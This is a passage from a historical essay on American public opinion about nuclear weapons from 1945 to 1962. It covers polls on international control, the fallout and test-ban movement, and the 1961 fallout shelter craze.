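International control did even worse. A third of those interviewed could not say what the United Nations was for. Those who could overwhelmingly opposed letting it control the bomb, and most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret away to foreigners. Many of the same people had just said that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. Earlier polls collected by Zaidi and Dafoe contain similar contradictions. In September 1945, about 70% did not want to share the secret, though 90% doubted that the country could keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted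 the major powers to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council. Perhaps people preferred the agreement because it would not have required the United States to give anything up.

By other measures, support for world government looked much stronger. In a 1946 Gallup poll, 52% favored national disarmament with an international police force and 24% opposed it, according to *A Long March* (Weigel, 1987), and 17 state legislatures passed resolutions for world government. Eberhart's results suggest that this support was shallow. People endorsed international cooperation in principle, but on particular questions they thought first of immediate American interests.

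### From international control to superiority

Boyer's history of these years, *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985), is the main source for the view that the alarm ended up strengthening support for the bomb. He argues that by 1950 Americans had come to see the weapon they had dreaded five years earlier as "the shield of the Republic" (quoted in the blog post *Paul Boyer's By the Bomb's Early Light*, 2013). As he summarizes the argument in *Fallout*, the scientists taught people that an atomic attack would be unbearable and offered international control as the way to prevent one. Control failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. People who still feared an attack now concluded that they would be safest if their country had more and bigger weapons than anyone else. When Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly supported him.

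Boyer goes further and says that the arms race and the anti-Soviet mood "were rooted in the very terror" the scientists had cultivated. This seems too strong. The public wanted to keep the secret of the bomb in September 1945, when the scientists had hardly begun their warnings. Most people never accepted international control, so their fear did not have to change direction when that plan failed. The Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948, the blockade of Berlin and the Soviet test would have made many Americans want a larger arsenal even if Urey had written nothing. The scientists can fairly be blamed for giving warnings that were equally good arguments for nuclear superiority. Anyone who believed that atomic war would be a catastrophe, and that Stalin would never accept inspection, could reasonably want more bombs.

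Anticommunism also made it risky to argue for anything else. In February 1946 the press reported that Soviet spies were after atomic secrets. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, may have leaked the story. Zaidi and Dafoe write that even scientists became less willing to support international control after rumors that the House Un-American Activities Committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge. In 1948 the committee denounced the physicist Edward Condon as a weak link in atomic security, and the FBI eventually collected more than 1,500 pages on Einstein. According to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*, William Higinbotham, who ran the Federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop and briefed them on an allied group the Bureau suspected of Communist ties. The encyclopedia entry *Nuclear Protest Movements* notes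 that a rival, Communist-led peace movement attacked Western but not Soviet nuclear policy. Its Stockholm petition must have made it easier to dismiss disarmament as a Soviet cause.

Meanwhile the government tried to calm the public. In September 1945 the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett described people in Hiroshima dying of a mysterious "atomic plague". American officials denied that radiation sickness existed, and Burchett lost his press credentials. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, toured the country promising a golden future of atomic power and medicine. In 1948 the commission and its contractors held a month-long exhibition, "Man and the Atom", in Central Park. That year 61% of college-educated Americans told Gallup that atomic energy would do more good than harm in the long run, although the publicity may not have been the reason.

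Officials also said as little as possible about the growing danger. The Harvard Crimson's *The People and the A-Bomb* (1953) complained that when one senior official asked what to say about the power of Soviet hydrogen bombs, the commission told him to say he didn't know.

### Korea as the test case

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, put Americans in combat with an ally of the nuclear-armed Soviet Union, and public expectation of war rose to its highest recorded level. No movement against nuclear weapons appeared then, which suggests that expecting a war is not enough to produce such a movement.

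The existing movement collapsed instead. The United World Federalists, the largest group advocating world government, had 40,000 members in 1949, but their leader, Cord Meyer, left to join the CIA. Weigel reports that by 1951, 16 states had withdrawn their resolutions for world government. The Emergency Committee had already split over the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe opposed and Edward Teller supported, and it disbanded in 1950 or 1951.

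Many Americans wanted to use the bomb. In August 1950, 28% favored using it in Korea. By late 1951, slightly more than half supported dropping atomic bombs on "military targets". Some of the increase may come from that phrase, which invited people to disregard civilians. In November 1950, Truman said at a press conference that the use of the bomb had always been under "active consideration", and the British prime minister flew to Washington to talk him out of it. In 1951, the country singer Roy Acuff asked Stalin in a song whether he had a place to hide when the atomic bombs started falling.

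The Korean War rules out the simplest theory, that a public which expects war will turn against the weapons. Fear may lead to protest only when people can see a believable remedy, and the comparison with 1946 fits that explanation. Only a quarter of the public was worried in 1946, but a plan was before the United Nations, and thousands of people campaigned for it. In 1951 far more people expected a war, but nobody had a disarmament plan that Moscow was likely to accept. But by then American soldiers were also dying in Korea, and protesters risked being taken for Communists. Many people also thought they did have a remedy in American atomic superiority, and the polls do not show how worried people were in 1951.

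### The scientists' second thoughts

Some people had objected to the use of fear from the beginning. Bohr wanted the scientists to say more about what countries could gain by cooperating. The critic Lewis Mumford wrote in 1946 that the louder the scientists shouted, "the more inaudible their voices become". Lilienthal warned in 1947 that fear was "an unreliable ally", though as a promoter of atomic energy he had his own reasons to say so. The hydrogen bomb revived the argument. In *The Hydrogen Bomb* (Engineering and Science Monthly, 1950), the physicist Robert Bacher complained that some scientists' statements had been very frightening, and that some concerned events too improbable to consider seriously.

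The most damaging criticism came from Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin* and a leader of the campaign. In January 1951 he wrote that the scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational and had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred". He thought they had left the public "half-educated", aware of how terrible the bomb was but not that negotiation was the best way to escape it. His regret is evidence of how the campaign looked to an insider, but he may have overestimated its influence, as Boyer probably does. Eberhart's survey suggests that most people were neither terrified nor persuaded.

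Smithsonian Magazine's *Atomic Energy Campaign* (2023) attributes the failure of the scientists' publicity campaign to their disagreements and disorganization. In 1946 Higinbotham had asked the Ad Council, the advertising industry's public-service organization, to help spread the message that there was no defense against atomic weapons. The campaign's failure may explain why so few people understood international control, but international control would have needed Stalin's agreement even if the campaign had been better run.

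The scientists did win one of their two aims. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 (the McMahon Act) put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy. The rival May-Johnson bill would have given control to the military, and the spy stories had increased support for it. Weigel counts the act as a success for the scientists. Boyer says it created only "the appearance of civilian control", and the new commission did go on building bombs. It is also hard to say how much public alarm contributed to the act, because some thirty scientists had gone to Washington in late 1945 to lobby for their case. But Congress could pass this law without Soviet agreement, so on this aim, at least, frightened voters could demand something their representatives were able to deliver.

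## Radioactive fallout and the test-ban movement, 1954 to 1963

The atomic scientists of the 1940s had warned about a war that might never happen, but fallout reached people in peacetime, much of it from their own government's weapons tests. On March 1, 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini atoll, code-named Castle Bravo, spread radioactive ash over about 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. The crew of the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat 85 miles away, came down with radiation sickness, and one of them died.

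The Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both developing nuclear weapons and protecting the public from radiation. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced in 1954 that the tests produced far too little radiation to hurt anyone. *Edward Lewis and Radioactive Fallout* (Caron, 2003) describes how this angered the Caltech geneticist Alfred Sturtevant. Sturtevant told a scientific meeting that June that radiation caused mutations in proportion to the dose, and that almost certainly no dose was too small to cause any. He thought the tests might be worth the risk and was not campaigning against them, but he wanted officials to admit that the risk existed.

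The first atomic bombs had dropped most of their fallout nearby, but hydrogen bombs threw debris into the stratosphere, and it came down all over the world, sometimes years later. In 1955 radioactive rain fell on Chicago. A home shelter might protect a family for a few weeks after an attack, but it could not keep contamination out of the food supply. In 1957 a newspaper reader in Salt Lake City, downwind of the Nevada test site, complained that Americans had "all the conditions of that fearful war, with none of the causes". Robey, who quotes the letter, argues that fallout brought new people into the debate because it threatened their own health and their children's.

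### From pasture to baby teeth

Most of the worry was about strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions that loses half its radioactivity in about 29 years. It settled on pasture and passed into the milk of cows that grazed there. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in people's diets, according to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey original booklet*. Because strontium-90 is chemically similar to calcium, the body built it into bone, where it could cause leukemia and bone cancer. Early in 1957 a Columbia University team reported much higher concentrations in children's bones than in adults', because children's bones were still growing.

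The amounts of fallout in milk were usually tiny, and supporters of testing correctly pointed out that Americans received more radiation from medical X-rays and natural sources. But parents could refuse an unnecessary X-ray more easily than they could stop giving their children milk, which they had been told for decades that children needed.

The fallout scare peaked in 1959, when no country was testing nuclear weapons. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had begun a voluntary moratorium at the end of October 1958, after hurrying to finish their tests. The United States alone exploded 77 devices in the first ten months of 1958, slightly more than in the previous four years combined. Robey reports that fallout then reached its highest level yet. In August and September 1959, the *Saturday Evening Post* ran a two-part feature, "Fallout: The Silent Killer". Public alarm seems to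 have followed the contamination, and news about it, more closely than the explosions themselves.

Scientists and other residents of St. Louis founded the Committee for Nuclear Information in April 1958 and began collecting baby teeth that December. Teeth take up strontium as bones do, and children lose their baby teeth anyway, so the committee could measure exposure without harming anyone. Schools, churches, dentists and scout troops helped collect 320,000 teeth, according to Alvarez and Mangano (2022). Each child who gave a tooth received a button with the words "I gave my tooth to science".

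The survey's best-known result is that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950, according to *Incisors in the heartland* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. This comparison came too late to influence the test-ban debate, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their teeth until about 1969. The survey's laboratory did not open until 1961, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia, but some findings were ready by 1963, when the physician Eric Reiss presented them to the Senate in support of the treaty. In its first years, though, the survey probably spread concern more by asking for teeth than by measuring them, because any parent who sent one in had learned that it might contain bomb debris.

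### How many people would die

Scientists broadly agreed that fallout would cause some harmful mutations in future generations. In 1956 the National Academy of Sciences reported that geneticists completely agreed that any dose of radiation, however small, could cause such mutations. The cancer risk was more controversial. In May 1957 the Caltech geneticist Edward Lewis published a study of leukemia in four groups of people exposed to radiation: survivors of the atomic bombings, radiologists, infants treated with X-rays, and adults treated with X-rays for a spinal disease. Caron explains that leukemia increased in direct proportion to dose across these groups. Lewis concluded that there was probably no threshold dose below which radiation was harmless.

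If there was a threshold dose for leukemia and fallout stayed below it, fallout would give nobody the disease. If there was no threshold, as Lewis argued, even a minute risk to each person would kill thousands in a world population of nearly three billion. Lewis had only one small set of data on doses below 100 rem (a unit of radiation dose), and typical doses from fallout were far lower. His own division at Caltech, the biology division, acknowledged that year that a threshold would also fit the evidence.

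The geochemist Harrison Brown used Lewis's results to estimate fallout's effect on the leukemia rate for the *Saturday Review*. If testing stopped at once, the strontium-90 already released would raise the rate by 0.1%. Several more decades of testing at the 1957 rate would raise it by 0.5%. Exposure at the level that official guidelines called safe for the general population would raise it by 10%. The magazine's science editor, John Lear, estimated that this "safe" dose would cause between 150 and 3,000 additional American deaths a year. Lear also noted that experts had cut the maximum permissible dose from 0.5 roentgens a week in 1935 to 0.3 in 1946 and 0.096 in 1957, which gave little reason to trust the current figure.

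Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Caltech, gave totals instead of percentages. In the spring of 1957 he said that the tests so far had already killed 10,000 people or made them ill with leukemia. In a televised debate in February 1958, he estimated that continued testing would cause genetic disease in 15,000 children a year, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *The Pauling-Teller Debate*. That November he said that a single large bomb test would sacrifice 15,000 unborn children and that each year of testing would probably kill 15,000 people then living, according to Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009). Time's *The Atom* reported his later estimate that one 50-megaton bomb would cause physical defects in 40,000 babies over the next few generations, and 400,000 more defective births or stillbirths over 6,000 years.

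These figures count different things over different periods, and few listeners are likely to have kept them apart. Pauling also applied Lewis's leukemia estimate to much of the world's population, which Lewis was reluctant to do. But he had a good reason for using totals. Pauling (1958) wrote that every human being was important, so it was better to calculate how many would suffer or die than to talk about a "negligible effect".

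Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, said in a debate that no decent statistics had proved that fallout caused cancer, and that small amounts of radiation might even be helpful. He was right that nobody had detected any deaths from fallout. But an increase of half a percent in leukemia would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation, so the lack of statistical proof was weak evidence that fallout wasn't killing people.

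In April 1957, the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer appealed for an end to testing in a broadcast that reached about fifty countries, though not the United States. His main objection was that testing sacrificed the whole world's health for the military security of a few nations. Willard Libby, a chemist and member of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied without claiming that fallout was harmless. He wrote that living in certain kinds of brick house could add many times more radiation than fallout did, and that giving up the tests would put the survival of the free world at risk. In a letter to Eisenhower that Robey quotes, a Californian named William Evans argued that the number of victims was irrelevant, because nobody would hold a lottery to choose even one person on whom to test a new weapon.

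Libby's comparison does not refute this objection, because people can choose where they live and because fallout also landed on countries that gained nothing from the tests. But anyone who believed that testing helped prevent nuclear war could accept all of Pauling's figures and still want the tests to continue, so better data on leukemia would not have settled the argument.

### SANE, the students and the women's strike

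Scientists again supplied much of the movement's authority. Pauling's petition for an international agreement to stop testing collected 2,000 signatures from American scientists within two weeks in 1957, and eventually 11,021 signatures from 49 countries. About a third of the signers were biologists. Caron adds that most leading American scientists did not sign.

The largest new organization was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Veteran peace activists planned it in 1957 and recruited two cochairmen: Norman Cousins, the editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a Quaker. That November, SANE announced in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement, "We are facing a danger unlike any danger that has ever existed." Other newspapers reprinted the advertisement, and local groups that had formed on their own joined SANE. By the summer of 1958 it had about 25,000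 members in 130 chapters. That was about one American adult in 4,000, but SANE was mainly a publicity and lobbying organization and could reach far more people than it enrolled. One of its later advertisements showed the pediatrician Benjamin Spock frowning at a little girl, with the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried".

Pacifists used more direct methods. In February 1958 a small crew set sail for Hawaii in a ketch called the *Golden Rule*, planning to go on into the Pacific test zone, but court orders and the Coast Guard stopped them. Students in Chicago founded the Student Peace Union in 1959. In May 1960 thousands of people came to a SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, where the speakers ranged from Alfred Landon, a former Republican presidential candidate, to the socialist Norman Thomas. Five thousand of them then marched with Thomas to the United Nations.

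SANE began to split the same month, just after its biggest success. Senator Thomas Dodd of Connecticut, who was leading an inquiry into communist subversion, charged that communists had infiltrated the organization. Henry Abrams, who had organized the rally, had refused to answer the inquiry's questions. Cousins dismissed him, and SANE's board declared that communists were not welcome as members. The board presumably hoped to protect SANE's reputation, since *Time* had already likened its aims to those of "the sworn enemies of religion, liberty and peace itself". Pauling withdrew his sponsorship in protest at the purge, and SANE lost many of its most active members, many of its New York chapters and much of its student support.

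The split weakened SANE, but the wider movement kept growing. Women had been organizing against fallout for years, often as mothers. In 1957 two women in Connecticut collected about 2,000 signatures in two weeks and took them to the White House, and nine women in Chicago arranged parent-teacher meetings about fallout. On November 1, 1961, two months after the Soviet Union resumed testing, Women Strike for Peace called women away from their homes and jobs for a day of protest. If the usual estimate of fifty thousand is right, twice as many women took part as SANE had members in 1958. Women Strike for Peace had no formal membership, which would have made a purge difficult.

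### Public support for a mutual ban

The political scientist Eugene Rosi reviewed nine years of polls in a 1965 article, *Mass and Attentive Opinion on Nuclear Weapons Tests and Fallout*. He distinguished the mass public from the attentive public, the minority who follow foreign affairs closely. Graham estimates this minority at 25% to 40% of the public, depending on the issue. According to Robey, Rosi found that polls before 1958 showed strong opposition to stopping American tests unilaterally, but fairly large majorities for an agreement that also bound other countries.

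Two Gallup questions collected by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers show how much support for a test ban depended on other nations stopping too. In April 1957, 64% said the United States should agree to stop testing if all other nations did, including Russia. In April 1958, Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 60% said no. Between the two polls, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which may have hardened opinion. But someone who wanted a mutual ban and distrusted Moscow could have said yes in 1957 and no in 1958 without changing their mind.

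By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue the moratorium on nuclear testing, a figure Boyer takes from Rosi's article. The 64% who supported a mutual halt in 1957 are a fairer baseline than the 28% who wanted the United States to stop testing in April 1958, because the moratorium was also mutual. That comparison suggests support rose by about 13 points, and some of the rise may reflect a preference for keeping an existing arrangement.

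Boyer says the campaign "unquestionably intensified" opposition to testing. This is plausible, but Graham, who thinks the public responds mainly to events, found no evidence that opinions on arms control spread from activists and experts to the attentive public and then to everyone else. Scientists and activists helped put fallout in the news, so their influence is difficult to separate from that of events.

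Boyer notes that opposition to testing fell when Soviet-American tension increased and rose again when it eased. This fits the polls, in which expectation of war was low in the second half of 1959, when support for the moratorium was high. Fear of fallout increased opposition to testing, but fear of the Soviet Union reduced it, because more people saw the tests as protection when war seemed close. Expecting a war had not been enough to create a movement during the Korean War, and the growth of one in the late 1950s suggests that it was not necessary either.

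Even when tension made the wider public more willing to accept nuclear testing, its resumption could bring committed opponents onto the streets. The women's strike, for example, took place in the autumn of 1961, soon after the Berlin crisis had raised expectations of war.

### A treaty that allowed underground tests

Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. The main difficulty was underground explosions, because the United States and Britain wanted to inspect suspicious events inside the Soviet Union. In August 1962 the two countries also offered a treaty banning tests only in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, with no international inspection. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviets accepted much the same terms the following summer, after the Cuban missile crisis.

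The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963, and the Senate approved it on September 24 by 80 votes to 19. The journalist I. F. Stone wrote, "Peace has broken out". The conservative editor David Lawrence said the word of the moment was "euphoria". The public seems to have been pleased but calmer. In August, 61% told Gallup that the Senate should approve the treaty, 18% said it should not, and 21% had no opinion.

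After the treaty, both superpowers moved their tests underground and went on developing new weapons. Alvarez and Mangano call the treaty the first global environmental agreement, but say that it did not slow the nuclear buildup. On one view, the movement declined so quickly because the treaty removed the fallout that had led people to protest. SANE had made the health effects of fallout its central argument, and underground tests in Nevada gave parents in St. Louis little reason to worry about fallout in milk.

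The movement stayed active during the moratorium, even though all three countries stopped testing for almost three years. Students founded the Student Peace Union, and SANE held its largest rally. Debris from the 1958 tests was still falling in 1959, and any of the three governments could resume testing at any time, as the Soviet Union eventually did. The movement therefore still had a permanent ban to demand, and the treaty later met most of that demand.

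The treaty did not immediately remove the fallout. Strontium-90 from earlier tests kept falling from the stratosphere, and children born in 1963 were heavily contaminated. Public concern faded long before the strontium did, so people must have been responding partly to the news that their government had dealt with the problem. Many thought it had dealt with more than fallout. Stone, for example, was celebrating peace. According to Wittner, the treaty and the improvement in Soviet-American relations convinced many activists, as well as the general public, that the era of nuclear crisis was over.

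The argument about fallout is therefore probably right about many of the movement's supporters, but it is incomplete, because the movement's leaders wanted much more than an end to fallout. The speakers at Madison Square Garden called for an end to the arms race, and Pauling hoped a test ban would be the first step toward disarmament. But they had attracted wide support by talking about a danger to children's health, and supporters who joined for that reason could reasonably feel in 1963 that they had won. France and China did not sign the treaty and continued to test in the atmosphere, China until 1980, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders*. Their tests did not revive the American movement, perhaps because they produced much less fallout and because American voters had no way to stop them.

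## The fallout shelter craze of 1961

Fallout made nuclear war harder to escape, but civil defense officials could recommend a practical defense against it. A family close to an explosion could do little to save itself, but farther away, where the main danger was radioactive dust, people could survive by staying behind enough concrete or earth for about two weeks. In 1961 President Kennedy urged Americans to follow this advice while warning them of a possible war over Berlin. Millions asked for instructions, but very few built a shelter. Their response provides some evidence about whether advice on protection calms or alarms people.

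### Enough fear to prepare

In the 1950s, officials wanted Americans to be afraid enough to prepare for a nuclear attack, but not so afraid that they panicked. The philosopher Guy Oakes argues in *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993) that civil defense existed mainly to support deterrence. Moscow would believe American threats only if the public seemed willing to risk a nuclear war, and the public would take that risk only if it expected to survive. *Exposed to Nuclear Energy*, drawing on Oakes's later book, describes the officials' goal as "nuclear fear" without "nuclear terror".

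In 1953 Val Peterson, head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, published an article in *Collier's* called "Panic: The Ultimate Weapon?" According to Smithsonian magazine's *Would You Pass the Panic-Proof Test?*, the article included invented headlines, one of them about 40,000 deaths in Buffalo.

The government tried to counter panic with planning. Project East River, a study the government commissioned in 1951, divided the response to a nuclear attack into tasks small enough for trained volunteers to manage. In 1952, three truck convoys carried an exhibition called "Alert America" to about seventy cities, where 1.1 million people saw it. From 1954, the government rehearsed a nuclear war every year in an exercise called Operation Alert. The 1955 exercise assumed 8.2 million deaths, and some 15,000 federal employees left Washington for secret sites during it.

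Oakes shows that this rehearsal persuaded Eisenhower of the opposite of what it was meant to prove. He told his cabinet that the ordinary ways of running the country would not work after an attack, and the following January he wrote in his diary of "digging ourselves out of ashes". The public still heard that it could survive by following a few simple rules.

Oakes concludes that civil defense was either impossible or unnecessary. It relied on working roads, hospitals and utilities, so it would fail if an attack destroyed them, and if they survived, the country would already have shown that it could recover. This argument is too simple, because fallout could drift over a town with undamaged roads and hospitals, and the people there would still need shelter.

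Most Americans ignored the advice. The historian Kenneth Rose writes in *One Nation Underground* (2001), his history of the fallout shelter, that by 1960 the overwhelming majority had not prepared for nuclear war or even thought about it. In a 1960 Gallup poll that The Awl's *Atomic Moms* reports, 71% said they would support a law requiring communities to build public shelters, but only 11% had taken any steps themselves. Robey describes a lasting disagreement behind such figures, in which officials presented survival as each citizen's duty while many citizens thought the state owed it to them.

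The Eisenhower administration had promoted home shelters with manuals and display models since 1958. The country had only about 1,500 when Kennedy took office, according to American Heritage's *The fallout-shelter craze of 1961* (1980). Expectation of war had fallen during most of the years of Operation Alert. Advice about protection evidently caused little alarm by itself.

### From May to December 1961

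In May 1961, shortly before he met the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna, Kennedy called on television for a national shelter program. Boyer thinks he wanted to show his strength of will. His speech on July 25 started the craze. Khrushchev was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany by the end of the year, and the treaty might close off West Berlin. Kennedy told an audience of 50 million that the United States would meet force with force. He asked for $207 million for civil defense, which Congress voted in August, and promised to let every citizen know what steps to take "without delay". Within days the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) said it would insure loans for home shelters.

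In August, as East Germany closed the border in Berlin, civil defense offices struggled to keep up with calls and letters. They eventually gave out 22 million copies of *The Family Fallout Shelter*, a pamphlet from the Eisenhower years. At the end of August, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing.

The shelter business boomed in September. *Life* devoted much of an issue to shelters and opened it with a letter from Kennedy. In two months the industry had grown from forty manufacturers to 120 with government approval and hundreds more without it. Bishop's *The Struggle to Sell Survival* (2019) describes car dealers, real estate agents and swimming pool contractors who became survival specialists almost overnight. One Las Vegas pool company turned an old pool design upside down and called it a shelter. On October 5 Kennedy publicly asked Americans to build shelters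 for their families, but by December his advisers were steering him away from the idea.

The effect of the shelter advice is hard to measure because the Berlin crisis would have frightened people anyway. Polls recorded a sharp rise in expectation of war by September, but the border closure and the Soviet tests had also happened by then. Still, a Chicago housewife told a reporter that Kennedy had scared her especially "when he started talking about civil defense and bomb shelters". Her reaction makes sense, because a president who tells people to dig without delay implies that he thinks an attack is possible soon. The advice probably amplified a fear that the crisis had already started, since the same pamphlet had attracted little interest in calmer years.

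### The case for shelters and the scientists' reply

Supporters of shelters claimed that the vast majority of Americans could survive a nuclear attack. *Life* estimated that 94% could survive if everyone had shelters, according to American Heritage. Susquehanna University's *Fallout Shelters*, a set of reading notes on Rose's book, gives the magazine's figure as 97%. Willard Libby, the chemist who had defended nuclear testing against Albert Schweitzer, put survival at 90% to 95% in a series of newspaper articles. He also announced that he had built a thirty-dollar shelter in his backyard, but a brush fire later destroyed part of it.

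The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn made a better argument for shelters. He thought the Soviet Union would probably attack American missiles and bombers first and spare the cities, so that it could hold their people hostage while it bargained. Such an attack could spread fallout over large areas where the buildings were still standing, and shelters would save many people there. Kahn called the shelter program relatively inexpensive insurance against this kind of war. Civil defense officials added that a protected population could resist Soviet threats more firmly.

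Rose replies that both world wars began with restraints that disappeared as casualties mounted, and that an attack on military targets would kill huge numbers of civilians anyway. He thinks the case for civil defense fails once total war becomes likely. But even if Kahn's limited war was unlikely, a shelter could be worth having as insurance against it. The promise that more than nine in ten would survive is much harder to defend, because it depended on how the Soviet Union chose to attack.

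Scientists pointed out in the autumn that a bomb that explodes high in the air produces little fallout but can set fire to an enormous area. Gerard Piel, the publisher of *Scientific American*, said in November that a 50-megaton bomb would start a firestorm a hundred miles across and turn every home shelter inside it into a "firetrap". The physicist James Van Allen called Libby's articles extremely dangerous because they gave people a false sense of security. Many physicians had also come to doubt that they could do much for the survivors of a nuclear war. In December hundreds of Midwestern professors wrote to Kennedy that shelters were a "quack cure for cancer".

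Piel's figure of a hundred miles was less certain than it sounded. Rose notes that there was little hard data on firestorms, and that British bombers had tried to start one in every big raid on Germany before they succeeded at Hamburg in 1943. But the critics only had to show that fire could kill people far outside the area of blast damage, in suburbs where officials were recommending shelters. *Life* retreated in January 1962, four months after its special issue, and said only that shelters would "somewhat increase the chances of survival".

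### Whether to shoot a neighbor

In August a hardware dealer in Austin, Texas, told reporters that he had equipped his new shelter with four rifles to keep his neighbors out and a tear-gas gun in case they got in first. *Time* covered the subject under the headline "Gun Thy Neighbor?" According to *America* (2023), the article ended with clergymen who were almost all uneasy about shutting people out, one of whom said that a Christian should leave the shelter and give his place to anyone who wanted it. *American Heritage* is therefore not quite right to say that *Time* sided with the gunmen and that the clergy stayed silent until the end of September.

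Father L. C. McHugh, a Jesuit who had taught ethics at Georgetown University, objected that this meant loving one's neighbor more than oneself. In "Ethics at the Shelter Doorway," McHugh (1961) pointed out that a shelter has a fixed supply of space, food and medicine, so even one person too many reduces everyone's chances. He praised any man without dependents who gave up his own place, but argued that a father had no right to give up his children's. A father could admit outsiders if there was room to do so safely. Once his family was inside, he could repel intruders by any effective means, though McHugh left it to readers to decide whether to pack a revolver.

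The reaction was furious. Angus Dun, the Episcopal bishop of Washington, called it "utterly immoral" to drive neighbors away with a gun. He objected just as much to the preparation, appalled that people were getting ready, months in advance, to push their neighbors' children out. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr accused McHugh of justifying murder, and the evangelist Billy Graham and the Methodist bishops opposed home shelters altogether.

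McHugh's argument is persuasive for a shelter that is already full, since letting in a crowd might save nobody. But a shelter is full because of an earlier decision about how many places to build and for whom, so his argument is a weak defense of a national policy that left most people without a place and made their safety depend on what their neighbors owed them.

The dispute also spread beyond individual families. Keith Dwyer, the civil defense coordinator of Riverside County, California, advised residents to keep pistols in their survival kits in case refugees came from Los Angeles. Owners may have been less ruthless. In a 1987 survey by Nehnevajsa, 72% of people with basements said they would share them as fallout shelters, although this was easy to promise when no attack was expected.

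### What a household had to weigh

Shelter prices ranged from $150 for basic materials to well over $10,000 for a luxury model. A steel kit from the Kelsey-Hayes company, which *Life* had featured, cost $725. Prefabricated shelters averaged about $2,000, or roughly $16,000 in 2016 dollars.

Kits also took a lot of work. The manufacturer told James Byrne, a plywood dealer in Detroit, that two men could assemble the Kelsey-Hayes shelter in two to four hours. His employees took ten hours, and then found they would need another ten to pour several cubic yards of sand into the walls and roof. The whole town of Elk Grove Village, Illinois, had wanted shelters, but the ground was too wet to dig them.

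A shelter's protection factor is the radiation dose outside divided by the dose inside. Suppose fallout would give a person in the open 4,000 rem over two weeks, about ten times the dose that kills half the people exposed to it. A protection factor of 40 would reduce this to 100 rem, which might make someone ill but would rarely kill, and a factor of 5,000 would reduce it to less than 1 rem. The government's standard was 5,000 in 1955, which required concrete walls 26 inches thick. Officials lowered it to 1,000 in 1958, 100 in 1960 and 40 in 1962. Rose says people still pictured very thick walls and high costs long after the standard had changed.

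A high protection factor would not save a family from the blast or the fire. Officials said in September that people in a home shelter twelve miles from a 100-megaton explosion had "an excellent chance". Piel estimated that a bomb half that size could burn everything within fifty miles. A family twenty miles from a large city therefore faced conflicting expert opinions about whether a home shelter would save it, and could not know whether the city was a target or how high the bomb would explode.

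These doubts greatly affected a shelter's value, as some invented but plausible numbers illustrate. Suppose the family thinks there is a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next few years. If war comes, the family has an even chance of escaping the blast and fire, and then an even chance of receiving fallout that would kill anyone without a shelter. If there is an 80% chance that everyone gets inside in time and the shelter works, it has a 2% chance of saving the family's lives. Many parents would pay $2,000 for that. But one civil defense official inspected thirty home shelters and found that twenty-seven failed the minimum requirements. If the shelter has only a 10% chance of working, the chance that it saves the family falls to 0.25%.

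A shelter was also useful only to a family that wanted to survive. Eisenhower told reporters in October that if he were in a fine shelter without his wife and children, he would just walk out, because he would not want to face that kind of world.

### How many people built one

Nobody knows how many home shelters Americans built. The available figures count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
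|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 | Home shelters in the country when Kennedy took office | American Heritage |
| About 3,070 | Shelters with FHA-backed financing, September to November 1961 | Bishop |
| 3,500 | Requests for shelter loans in the first year of the craze | American Heritage |
| 19 | Permit applications in Cook County, Illinois, by November 19, 1961 | American Heritage |
| 200,000 | Shelter kits sold in 1961 and 1962 | *Consumer Reports*, cited by Bishop |

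The largest figure is the least reliable. Bishop's source is the January 1962 issue of *Consumer Reports*, which could not have counted sales for the rest of that year. Many kits may also never have been built. Even if buyers had built every kit, there would have been only one shelter for every 900 Americans.

Bishop considers the loan records the most accurate, but they leave out everyone who paid in cash. Permit records miss the many people who built in secret. One Milwaukee manufacturer advertised that it used unmarked trucks. The true total was probably in the thousands or tens of thousands. If the two loan figures are comparable, nearly all the borrowing in the first year took place in three months.

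Most people who wanted shelters may have been unable to afford them. Oakes points out in *Mobilizing for World War III* (2013) that only 53% of American families owned their homes in 1960, so the shelter policy offered little to almost half the country. Bishop adds that decades of discriminatory lending had kept many nonwhite families out of the suburbs, where there was room to dig. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith told Kennedy that the program was "a design for saving Republicans and sacrificing Democrats". The Christian Science Monitor's *A house for Dr. Strangelove* describes a survey of Northampton residents in which interest in building a shelter was greatest among people with less education and lower social standing. Only one person in the sample had built one.

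### Why the market collapsed

Frank Norton, who owned the Atomic Shelter Corporation in Chicago, said in September 1961 that his best salesmen were Khrushchev and Kennedy. The following May he declared the market dead and estimated that 600 manufacturers had gone out of business. Historians often repeat this number as a count of bankruptcies, but it seems to come from Norton's guess.

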